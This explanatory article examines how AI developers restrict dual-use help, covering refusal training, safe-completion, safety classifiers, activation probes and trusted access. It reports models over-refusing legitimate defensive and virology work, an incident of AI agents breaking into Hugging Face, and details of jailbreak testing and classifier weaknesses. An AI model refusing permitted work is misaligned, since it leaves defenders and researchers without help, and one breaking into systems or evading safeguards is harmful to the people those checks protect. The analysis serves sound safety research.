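# Limiting dual-use help from AI models: refusal, restricted output and trusted access

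## Why the same request can be harmless or harmful

A dual-use request is a request to an AI model whose answer can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, depending on who asks and why. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example. A programmer may ask this to fix the flaws before anyone else finds them, while an intruder with a copy of someone else's program may ask it to find a way in. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine designers need the answer, but someone who wants a virus that evades the immune system might need it too.

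Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have three ways to limit this kind of help. They can train the model to refuse or to answer only in part. They can narrow the range of replies a system can give. Or they can reserve fuller help for people whose identity and work they have verified.

### What the text leaves out

A program has the same flaws whoever is looking for them, so the correct answer to either question is the same for a defender and an attacker. A system that judges only the text of the request can't tell the two apart, and any fixed rule must either help both or refuse both. Wybitul calls such requests the grey zone. Many requests fall outside it. For example, OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with stealing credentials, a decision that requires little knowledge of who is asking.

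Users can explain why they are asking, but an impostor can type "I work in a vaccine lab" as easily as a vaccinologist can. Wybitul reviews existing safety methods with this problem in mind. Unlearning, which tries to remove a body of knowledge from a trained model, takes no account of who is asking. Safety training and external filters do respond to context, but mostly to context the user supplied. He concludes that the missing evidence has to come from outside the conversation, for example from an identity check or a biosafety certificate. His paper is a proposal and doesn't test such a system, though this part of the argument hardly needs experimental support.

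Harm in the grey zone also depends a good deal on how detailed an answer is. Detail is part of content, so Wybitul overstates his case when he writes that the harm depends on context and not on content. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a default for the general public in which the model gives high-level explanations, which are useful to an expert, but withholds the step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need.

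The reasoning there rests on uplift: how much a model's help raises a person's chance of doing something, compared with what they could do without it. As a formula:

> uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

If a model's help raises someone's chance of finishing a project from 2% to 10%, the uplift is 8 percentage points. If their chance is 60% with or without the model, the uplift is zero, however alarming the conversation looks. Uplift can serve good ends as well as harmful ones. For example, a defender might find a flaw with the model's help that they would have missed alone, and a refusal would prevent that.

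Uplift depends on the asker's skills, equipment and other sources of information, none of which a request reliably reveals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, assesses biological uplift across the whole pathway to a weapon and concentrates on the bottlenecks, which differ between a lone attacker and a state programme. OpenAI hypothesises that a novice working with a known pathogen would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single reply getting past one layer of defence. A malicious expert can use high-level explanations just as an honest one can, so withholding detail protects less against experts.

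### Two errors and one threshold

A developer can err by withholding help from a legitimate user (over-refusal) or by giving help that serves a harmful purpose (under-refusal). OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "historically created friction for good-faith work" in security, which users experience as over-refusal.

Suppose a system gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and refuses everything that scores at or above a threshold *t*. Then:

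> over-refusal rate = P(score ≥ *t*, given a legitimate request)
>
> under-refusal rate = P(score < *t*, given a harmful request)

Lowering *t* makes the system refuse more requests, both harmful and legitimate, so the under-refusal rate can only fall or stay the same and the over-refusal rate can only rise or stay the same. Raising *t* has the opposite effect. A threshold could avoid both errors if every harmful request scored higher than every legitimate one, but two people who type the same words get the same score, even if only one of them intends harm.

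For one such wording the choice comes down to a comparison. Say a fraction *p* of the people who send it mean harm, the answer gives each of them uplift *u* towards damage *D*, and it gives each legitimate asker a benefit *B*. Refusing everyone is the better policy when

> *p* × *u* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If one asker in 10,000 means harm, refusal is the better choice only when the expected damage from helping that person exceeds 9,999 times the benefit of helping an ordinary asker. It might if the help could lead to a pandemic. For a fact in every textbook, the extra help a malicious asker gets from the answer (*u*) is close to zero, so refusal prevents almost no harm. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse a biology question that almost everybody asks innocently, though the same strictness would look absurd for most programming questions. But nobody knows *u* or the share of askers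 who mean harm (*p*) with any precision. OpenAI says its own biological assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would obtain a weapon.

The trade-off shows up in outside testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its BioTIER test on the safeguarded versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor Astra. According to OpenAI, the share of designated harmful requests that the system refused went up from 66.2% to 82.9%, and the share of benign requests that it allowed went down from 99% to 95.3%. Put as errors, under-refusal fell from 33.8% to 17.1% while over-refusal rose from 1% to 4.7%. (The test counts a reply that avoids the substance of the question as a refusal.)

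Those percentages come from a test set, and harmful requests are presumably much rarer in real traffic. If the same rates applied to a hypothetical 10,000 biology requests, ten of them harmful, the stricter system would stop one or two more of the harmful requests and refuse about 370 more legitimate ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the harmful requests were for.

Sol and Astra differ in more than a threshold, though, and a model that is better at telling requests apart can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI's own biology test, which scores the model without the surrounding monitors, has examples of both kinds of change:

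| Model | Severe requests: safe replies | Dual-use requests: safe replies | Benign requests: not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

Sol scores much higher than GPT-5.5 on benign requests and slightly lower on the other two types. Astra scores higher than GPT-5.5 on all three types, so better training did more than trade performance on one type for another, but Astra still scores about one point lower than Sol on benign requests. This kind of improvement reaches its limit when legitimate and harmful requests read the same.

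Averages also obscure which users a refusal rule affects most. Wybitul estimated from a keyword search of a million anonymised Claude conversations that 0.85% concerned the biology of pathogens. A rule that blocked all of them would barely change a developer's overall refusal rate, but it would make the product nearly useless to a virologist.

### The path of one request

The OpenAI system card gives enough detail to trace what happens when someone asks Astra to find vulnerabilities in their code, although several of the checks overlap in time.

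The same request can get different replies depending on the user's account. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, and under that boundary the model refuses most of the dual-use security work it would ordinarily do. Accounts in the company's trusted access programmes get a more permissive configuration, with access tiers based on how much the company has verified.

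A safety classifier then checks the request. This is a separate system that reads requests, replies or the model's internal activity and flags those that fall in a restricted category. Astra's first classifier is fast and crude, and decides only whether the conversation touches on cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. It should not flag a question about a birthday speech, but it probably flags the question about code, which the system then escalates to a slower monitor.

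OpenAI has trained the model to refuse some requests outright and to answer others as fully as policy allows, a method the company calls safe-completion. In higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a second check either blocks the reply or lets it resume.

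The slower monitor is a reasoning model that compares the reply with a taxonomy of threats and blocks anything in a high-risk category. For users without trusted access, this includes large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and the development of chained exploits, which use several flaws in sequence. Someone who wants a second look at one small program is asking for much less, and should be more likely to get an answer.

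Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, and when one flags a restricted topic, a less capable Opus model may answer instead. The user can see when this fallback happens. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the checks conservatively, that they would catch some harmless requests, and that fewer than 5% of sessions on average involved a fallback. That figure counts all fallbacks, including correct ones, so it is not an over-refusal rate.

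The last stage is later review, which covers accounts as well as single replies. OpenAI says that a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful whole, which is hard to detect by checking a single reply. An account that reaches a risk threshold gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then add monitoring, tighten the account's restrictions, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban them.

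The checks at these stages also affect honest users. Before the launch, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that they would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

The model and the classifiers around it can limit a single reply by refusing a request or answering only part of it. Verification checks the person at the account level. The remaining kind of limit restricts the range of possible replies, and Astra's path has no stage for it. Instead of writing freely, a system with this limit could only give replies from an approved output set, a fixed collection that the developer checks before any request arrives.

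### Keeping the model behind an interface

Every stage on that path works only if the request passes through a computer the developer controls. But developers have sometimes released a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, with no account and no monitoring.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications, and releasing a much smaller version instead. The company then released larger versions in stages and published the full weights about nine months after the announcement. OpenAI reported at that point that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that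 extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. The staged release gave the company time to look for problems, but once the full weights were public, it could no longer control who used them or for what.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3 in 2020, offering the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send text to a model on the developer's machines and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) gave revenue as one reason and the model's size as another, since few organisations could have run it. It also argued that a developer can adjust access to an API after harmful uses appear, but not to a published model. Early versions of all three limits were present from the start. OpenAI listed content filtering among the possible safeguards, favoured applications with constrained outputs over open-ended ones, and admitted only customers and uses it had approved.

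Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement structured access. He treats an AI system as a tool that people can use at arm's length as well as information that a developer can share. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, the plain-language version, describes letting people use and study the system only within a structure that prevents misuse and unwanted leaks of information. Shevlane distinguishes controls on use from controls on modification. Controls on use depend on controls on modification, because someone who can retrain a model can make it ignore rules about what it may answer. By his definition, GPT-3 counts as structured access but GPT-2 does not. Before the GPT-3 API, the debate was mostly about whether to publish. Afterwards, a developer could also decide who gets which capability, and change that decision later.

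Working with Microsoft, OpenAI detected and disrupted state-linked hacking groups that were using its models. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) argued that this would have been impossible if the groups had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI sells access to models and has an interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning is hard to dispute. However, this kind of disruption works only against people who need that particular model, and a capable open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, gives them an alternative.

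*Structured Access for Third Party Research* found that by the time of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, developers were releasing their leading systems mostly through online interfaces. According to the report, this makes misuse easier to prevent, but independent researchers who want to check a developer's claims have to use the same interface, with whatever access the developer chooses to give them.

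## Training a model to refuse or to answer in part

A developer can build refusal into the model itself. After a language model has learned to predict text, the developer usually trains it in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Refusal training uses both stages to teach the model to answer safe requests in full and decline unsafe ones. The reward for an unsafe request depends on whether the model declined, so the training does not encourage it to find the harmless part of an answer.

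Training a model to either answer or refuse works well enough when someone asks outright how to build a bomb. When a request is dual-use, the model still has to choose one or the other, often based on little more than how the request is phrased.

### The same facts in two wordings

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) show how arbitrary the results of refusal training can be. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that had gone through this training, about igniting a firework charge electrically from a distance. o3 gave specific figures and a list of parts when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused in one line when the wording was slightly blunter. Both versions asked for the same facts without giving a reason.

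A model could therefore refuse to help a person planning a village fireworks display and fully answer someone planning something worse, depending on how each phrased the question. OpenAI chose this pair to illustrate the problem, and one pair can't show how often it occurs. But the cause is general. Refusal training teaches a model which requests to turn down, and much less about what makes a reply dangerous.

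OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe-completion. When given the same prompt that o3 had answered, GPT-5 withheld the figures and explained why, pointed to published fireworks standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft questions for the supplier. A licensed pyrotechnician would have found o3's answer more useful. OpenAI presents the change as an improvement, and it probably is for the general public, but some legitimate users get less help than before.

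### From a written policy to three kinds of reply

Safe-completion applies the safety test to the reply instead of the request. OpenAI assigns each safety-related prompt to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and each category has a written specification of which replies are safe.

To make the supervised examples, the researchers attach the specification to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. They record the model's reasoning and its answer. Another model, also given the specification, judges the answers and filters out unsafe ones. The researchers then remove the specification and train on the original prompt with the recorded reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to apply the policy when the text is not in the prompt.

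OpenAI had already used this procedure on o1 and o3, but there the instruction was to decide between complying and refusing. Safe-completion gives the model three options. A harmless question gets a direct answer. If the policy restricts the content without ruling it out, the model gives high-level guidance and leaves out the operational detail. If no part of the answer would be safe, the model declines, gives a short reason and suggests something else. (GPT-5's reply about fireworks is closer to a refusal with suggestions than to a partial answer, which makes it a slightly odd showcase for the method.)

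### The reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, two grading models look at the prompt and the finished reply. One gives a helpfulness score *h* and the other a safety score *s*, each between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

> *r* = *h* × *s*

A reply that fully complies with the policy gets *s* = 1, a severe violation gets *s* = 0, and a borderline reply gets a value in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the reply does what the user asked, or indirect, when it explains a refusal well and offers a useful alternative.

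Here is how three replies to one dual-use question might compare, with scores invented for the purpose:

| Reply | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training would push the model towards the general guidance. The bare refusal scores only 0.10 even though it breaks no rule. Refusal training would have given it the top score if the request counted as unsafe. If no partial answer is safe, the model can still score above 0.10 by explaining its refusal and suggesting alternatives.

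Because OpenAI multiplied the two scores, a full answer that was a severe violation (*s* = 0) would get zero reward, however useful it was. If OpenAI had averaged them, that answer would get 0.50 and the bare refusal 0.55, a small difference when the answer might help someone hurt people.

The formula depends heavily on the safety grader, though. If the grader missed the danger in the full answer and gave it 0.7, the reward would be 0.70, and training would favour the harmful reply. The product also doesn't strictly enforce the policy. A reply with *h* = 0.9 that violates the policy slightly, with *s* = 0.8, gets a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the reward for the fully compliant general guidance. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as being as helpful as possible while "strictly adhering" to policy, but under a smooth penalty a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small violation.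 How often this happens depends on how harshly the grader scores borderline replies.

### What counts as too much help

OpenAI also had to rewrite the policy that the graders apply. Under the old rule on illicit behaviour, the model refused if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like it did. Under the new rule, graders check whether the reply would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Yuan and colleagues' examples include step-by-step procedures, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and help with ideas. The model can therefore answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of commonly known tactics, but not with instructions someone could follow.

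This is close to judging how much uplift a reply gives, but the grader can't see who is asking, so in practice the policy has to assume a typical asker. A reply that passes can still give a misuser some information, because "safe" here means below a threshold.

A user's intent still matters under the policy. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to anyone else. This is sensible, but it only works when users reveal their intent.

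*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument against refusing by topic. It proposes judging prompts along several dimensions of the trade-off between attack and defence, and lets each developer decide how much risk to accept.

### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, judged whether each reply was safe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

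The study compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in the type of safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could affect safety, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method.

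Within the controlled pair, the safe-completion model gave safe replies more often on dual-use prompts and about as often on benign and malicious ones. Its helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a full point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts means less than its size suggests, because the scale by definition gives a hard refusal the lowest mark, while a refusal with some safety advice gets a 2. The safe-completion model was also slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit wrongdoing, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were mostly of low severity.

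The production gap was wider. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 on safety by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

A separate test used 620 biology prompts. Most were questions whose fully detailed answers could help someone cause biological harm, and the rest only sounded dangerous. The controlled models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. The researchers then had a model grade the severity of the unsafe replies. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages measure how severe the failures were, not how common they were. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies.

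OpenAI had people compare pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers looked at each pair, in random order and without knowing which model had written which reply. They rated safety by their own judgement, since OpenAI didn't show them its policy, and chose the more helpful reply or called a tie.

| Pair | Model | Share judged safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
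|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal-trained | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled | Safe-completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Production | o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Production | GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The two models in the controlled pair differ so little in safety that the researchers describe them as matching. The gain in helpfulness is much larger.

All of this evidence comes from the developer, OpenAI, which invented the method, wrote the policy and chose the prompts. Models did most of the grading. The main safety grader applied OpenAI's policy, so its scores measure how well a model follows that policy, not whether the policy restricts the right content. The human reviewers were a useful check, and they agreed with the automatic graders about which models were better. But OpenAI chose them for their record on knowledge work, and they may not know which laboratory details a would-be attacker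 is missing.

The idea of a more constructive refusal has since spread. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers a model's refusals towards explanations and alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. These refusals are better, but a legitimate user who needed the answer still doesn't get it.

### Astra under attack

OpenAI has also trained its later models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its own rules. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

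The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. In the system card, OpenAI says it used attacking models to write the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat those earlier models, so it expected them to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks. OpenAI ran the tests without its production classifiers, and the prompts were far more hostile than ordinary traffic.

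A misuser can also try more than once. If the model had an independent 91.5% chance of refusing each attempt, it would refuse all of ten attempts only about 41% of the time (0.915 to the tenth power). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that can detect a persistent user. Still, a per-prompt refusal rate overstates how safe a model is against someone who keeps trying.

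A model that refused everything would score 100% on a jailbreak test, so jailbreak scores should be reported with a measure of over-refusal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. In the biology scores given earlier, however, Astra did slightly worse than Sol on benign requests.

### How often models turn away legitimate users

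Outside researchers have measured over-refusal on dual-use work several times in 2026, and their results look much worse than OpenAI's. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, used 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender. The three models they tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% overall, with a range from 6.6% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The refusals were concentrated in the work that mattered most to the defenders: 43.8% of requests about hardening a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. (The count includes vague answers that avoided the useful details, so some of these replies were partial.)

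The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But the presence of such words predicted refusals little better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them well. The models seem to have learned to associate refusal with meanings close to attacks rather than with particular words, and many defensive requests have such meanings.

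Refusal training can make a model refuse ordinary questions that resemble hazardous ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) placed ordinary virology questions and questions from a test of hazardous biological knowledge on a single scale from benign to hazardous. The two sets overlapped, with 43% of the virology questions falling within the range that held 90% of the hazardous ones. After plain refusal training, the model was as likely to refuse a virology question as a hazardous question at the same point on the scale, and it refused every question from both sets in the most hazardous part. When the model was instead trained to predict the answer and refuse at the same time, it refused about a third of the virology questions closest to the hazardous set. Some over-refusal therefore comes from the training method and is avoidable, though a refusal rate of one third is still high for virologists.

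Counting refusals alone can also mislead. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the target protein: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly regulated group of organisms and toxins. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from below 1% to about 95%. To see whether a model could distinguish the versions, the researchers subtracted its refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the most regulated ones. The model with the biggest difference, xAI's Grok 4.20, ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. A count of refusals also misses partial, hedged answers, which half of the 18 leading models often gave to the riskiest version.

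Even the riskiest prompts in that benchmark had a legitimate research purpose, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin. A high refusal rate on them shows that a model is reacting to the name of the target, and refusing may well be wrong. For a clearer test, the researchers added 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. Three models refused only about 1% of these, so their low refusal rates on the other prompts reflect a lack of limits more than good judgement.

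### Telling the model's refusals from the provider's

In the newest tests, a provider's safety classifier often blocks a request or passes it to a weaker model before the tested model receives it. Users see much the same thing as when the model itself refuses, but only the model's own refusals are evidence about its training.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine analyses adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the accompanying data. Depending on the model and the software around it, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination of model and software refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. For most combinations, the provider's filter was responsible for most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, the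 filter stopped 40% of routine tasks and the model declined only 4%. The filters seem to have reacted to alarming vocabulary, which was common in the published research but mostly absent from the disguised tasks.

In cybersecurity, the filters account for nearly everything. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) includes three requests for each of 430 vulnerable programs: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated every proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would need less work to use in an attack. The benchmark counts explanations and proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, and everything else as risky.

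Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through the developer's interface, refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Astra was at the lower end. It declined all 157 requests for low-risk proofs of concept and only five of the 430 requests for an explanation, so a rule that allowed explanations and refused everything else would have had almost the same result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was at the upper end and declined nearly half of the requests for an explanation as well. However, the count treats a fallback to the older Opus 5 as a refusal, and a real user might have got a decent answer from that model. Provider filters and fallbacks produced 99.5% of the refusals across the seven models, and the Astra model itself declined only twice.

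The filter nearly always acts first, so outsiders can hardly see what the training achieved, and OpenAI's scores for the model alone are difficult for them to check. None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models badly.

The same benchmark does support the idea of grading a reply by how much it helps. Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models a finished proof of concept and asked them to turn it into an exploit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, standing in for the attacker, succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with one of the highest-rated proofs and 15 of 27 without one, a difference of about 41 percentage points. The researchers found that the jump began between ratings 2 and 3, where they had drawn the line. But two experts rating the same proof of concept disagreed about which side of the line it fell on 17.6% of the time, so no training method could satisfy every expert.

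Over-refusal of this kind has already hindered a defender. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues report that the leading models refused to help with critical parts of the response to the attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

### What the model can't see

Honest defenders who meet a refusal will naturally explain who they are, but in the competition data such explanations were associated with more refusals. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of prompts that stated the user's authorisation, against 11.6% of prompts that didn't. People may explain themselves more when the request is sensitive, which could account for some of the gap. But when the researchers removed the statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have raised the refusal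 rate. Dishonest users make the same claims, and the models may have learned to associate them with misuse.

Newer models respond differently when users explain why they want help. Saebo and colleagues added everyday explanations, such as a class assignment or a job on a security team, to a sample of their tasks. Three of the five models barely changed their behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 became less willing to help with safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky ones. There is a case for either reaction, since honest users and impostors can give the same explanation.

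Better training doesn't remove this problem, because safe-completion graders are given only the prompt and the reply. But a developer can train a model to behave differently in response to a signal from another source, as OpenAI did with Astra's stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts. The looser limits for vetted users also rely on such a signal. With default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the defensive tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the configuration OpenAI offers to vetted defenders.

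## Classifiers that block a request or pass it to a weaker model

In tests by Saebo and colleagues, nearly every refusal came from safety classifiers or the fallbacks they triggered. One advantage of a separate classifier is that a developer can retrain it without retraining the model it guards. Anthropic did this at least twice for Claude Fable 5 between June and August 2026, once to block more and once to block less.

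### From a written policy to a classifier

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a written set of rules describing which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They used the rules to generate artificial examples of harmful and harmless text, altered the examples to add variety, and mixed in a large stock of harmless requests and replies. The harmless text helps prevent false alarms, since a classifier trained only on harmful examples might flag anything that mentioned a chemical.

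The trained classifier scores each text, and the developer partly controls how often the classifier refuses by choosing the threshold. In later experiments, Anthropic's researchers set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with real users.

If the policy changes, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. But the examples contain only text, so the classifier, like the model, has no information beyond the text.

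The 2025 system used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the model's reply as it appeared, without seeing the prompt. Some replies look harmless unless they are read alongside the prompt, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried a single "exchange classifier" that assesses the prompt and then checks each new batch of the reply against the whole conversation. Testers trying to break the system found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced.

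### A cheap check before an expensive one

The 2025 system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use. Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so most of the extra computing is wasted.

The researchers checked requests in two stages, as OpenAI does for Astra. A classifier that needs little computation passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. A mistaken flag at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't lead to a refusal by itself, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. With a small language model doing the screening, about 10% of traffic went on to the stronger classifier, and total computation fell by a factor of 5.4. The screening model accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, so the researchers looked for a screening method that needed even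 less.

They found it inside the model they were guarding. As a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

> probe score = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the activations at the current point in the text, *w* and *b* are the weights and constant learned in training, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. For a probe on one of Google's Gemma models, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A small separate language model would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

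The probe is tricky to train because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it. A harmful reply and a harmless one can begin with the same sentence, and simple training would teach the probe to give that sentence an intermediate score. The researchers instead concentrated training on the points where the probe gave the highest scores for harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word couldn't get a whole reply flagged as harmful.

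In the final system, the probe watches every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examines the exchange as well, and the system combines their scores (before the squeeze):

> final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe and the stronger classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic tested the combination on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The stronger classifier therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe escalated.

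| Design | Computing cost (2025-style pair = 100) | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then stronger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, but the improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Much of the apparent improvement must come from something other than the probe, possibly the choice of threshold.

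The refusal rate also includes requests that the system was right to stop. This policy covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists probably have the most harmless requests refused, however low the average refusal rate is.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get the final system to answer eight harmful questions. They found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight. No method got the system to answer all eight with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

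### Rare misuse and frequent false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people if misuse is rare. Suppose that 10 million requests include 100 malicious ones, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It stops 95 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones:

> malicious requests flagged = 0.95 × 100 = 95
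>
> legitimate requests flagged = 0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000
>
> share of flags that are correct = 95 ÷ 50,095 ≈ 0.19%

For each malicious request it stops, the classifier interrupts about 526 legitimate ones. Catching more malicious requests hardly changes this. Even if the classifier caught all 100, only 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of legitimate requests, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and nearly 2% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 legitimate requests.

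The share of malicious requests matters just as much, and nobody knows it precisely. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were malicious, about 16% of the requests flagged by the original classifier would be malicious. A rate of one malicious request in 1,000 might be more realistic for cyberattacks, which can make money, than for biological weapons, which very few people try to build.

A flag is therefore poor evidence that a particular user means harm. In the original example, a company that banned every flagged user would ban hundreds of honest people for each malicious one, assuming each request came from a different person. It makes more sense to respond to a flag in a way that inconveniences honest users only slightly.

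### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but with extra classifiers. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic also covered distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model.

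Anthropic used these classifiers to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus because it was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions would be enough. In one of its tests, the stronger model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

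In cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four classes of use:

| Class | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
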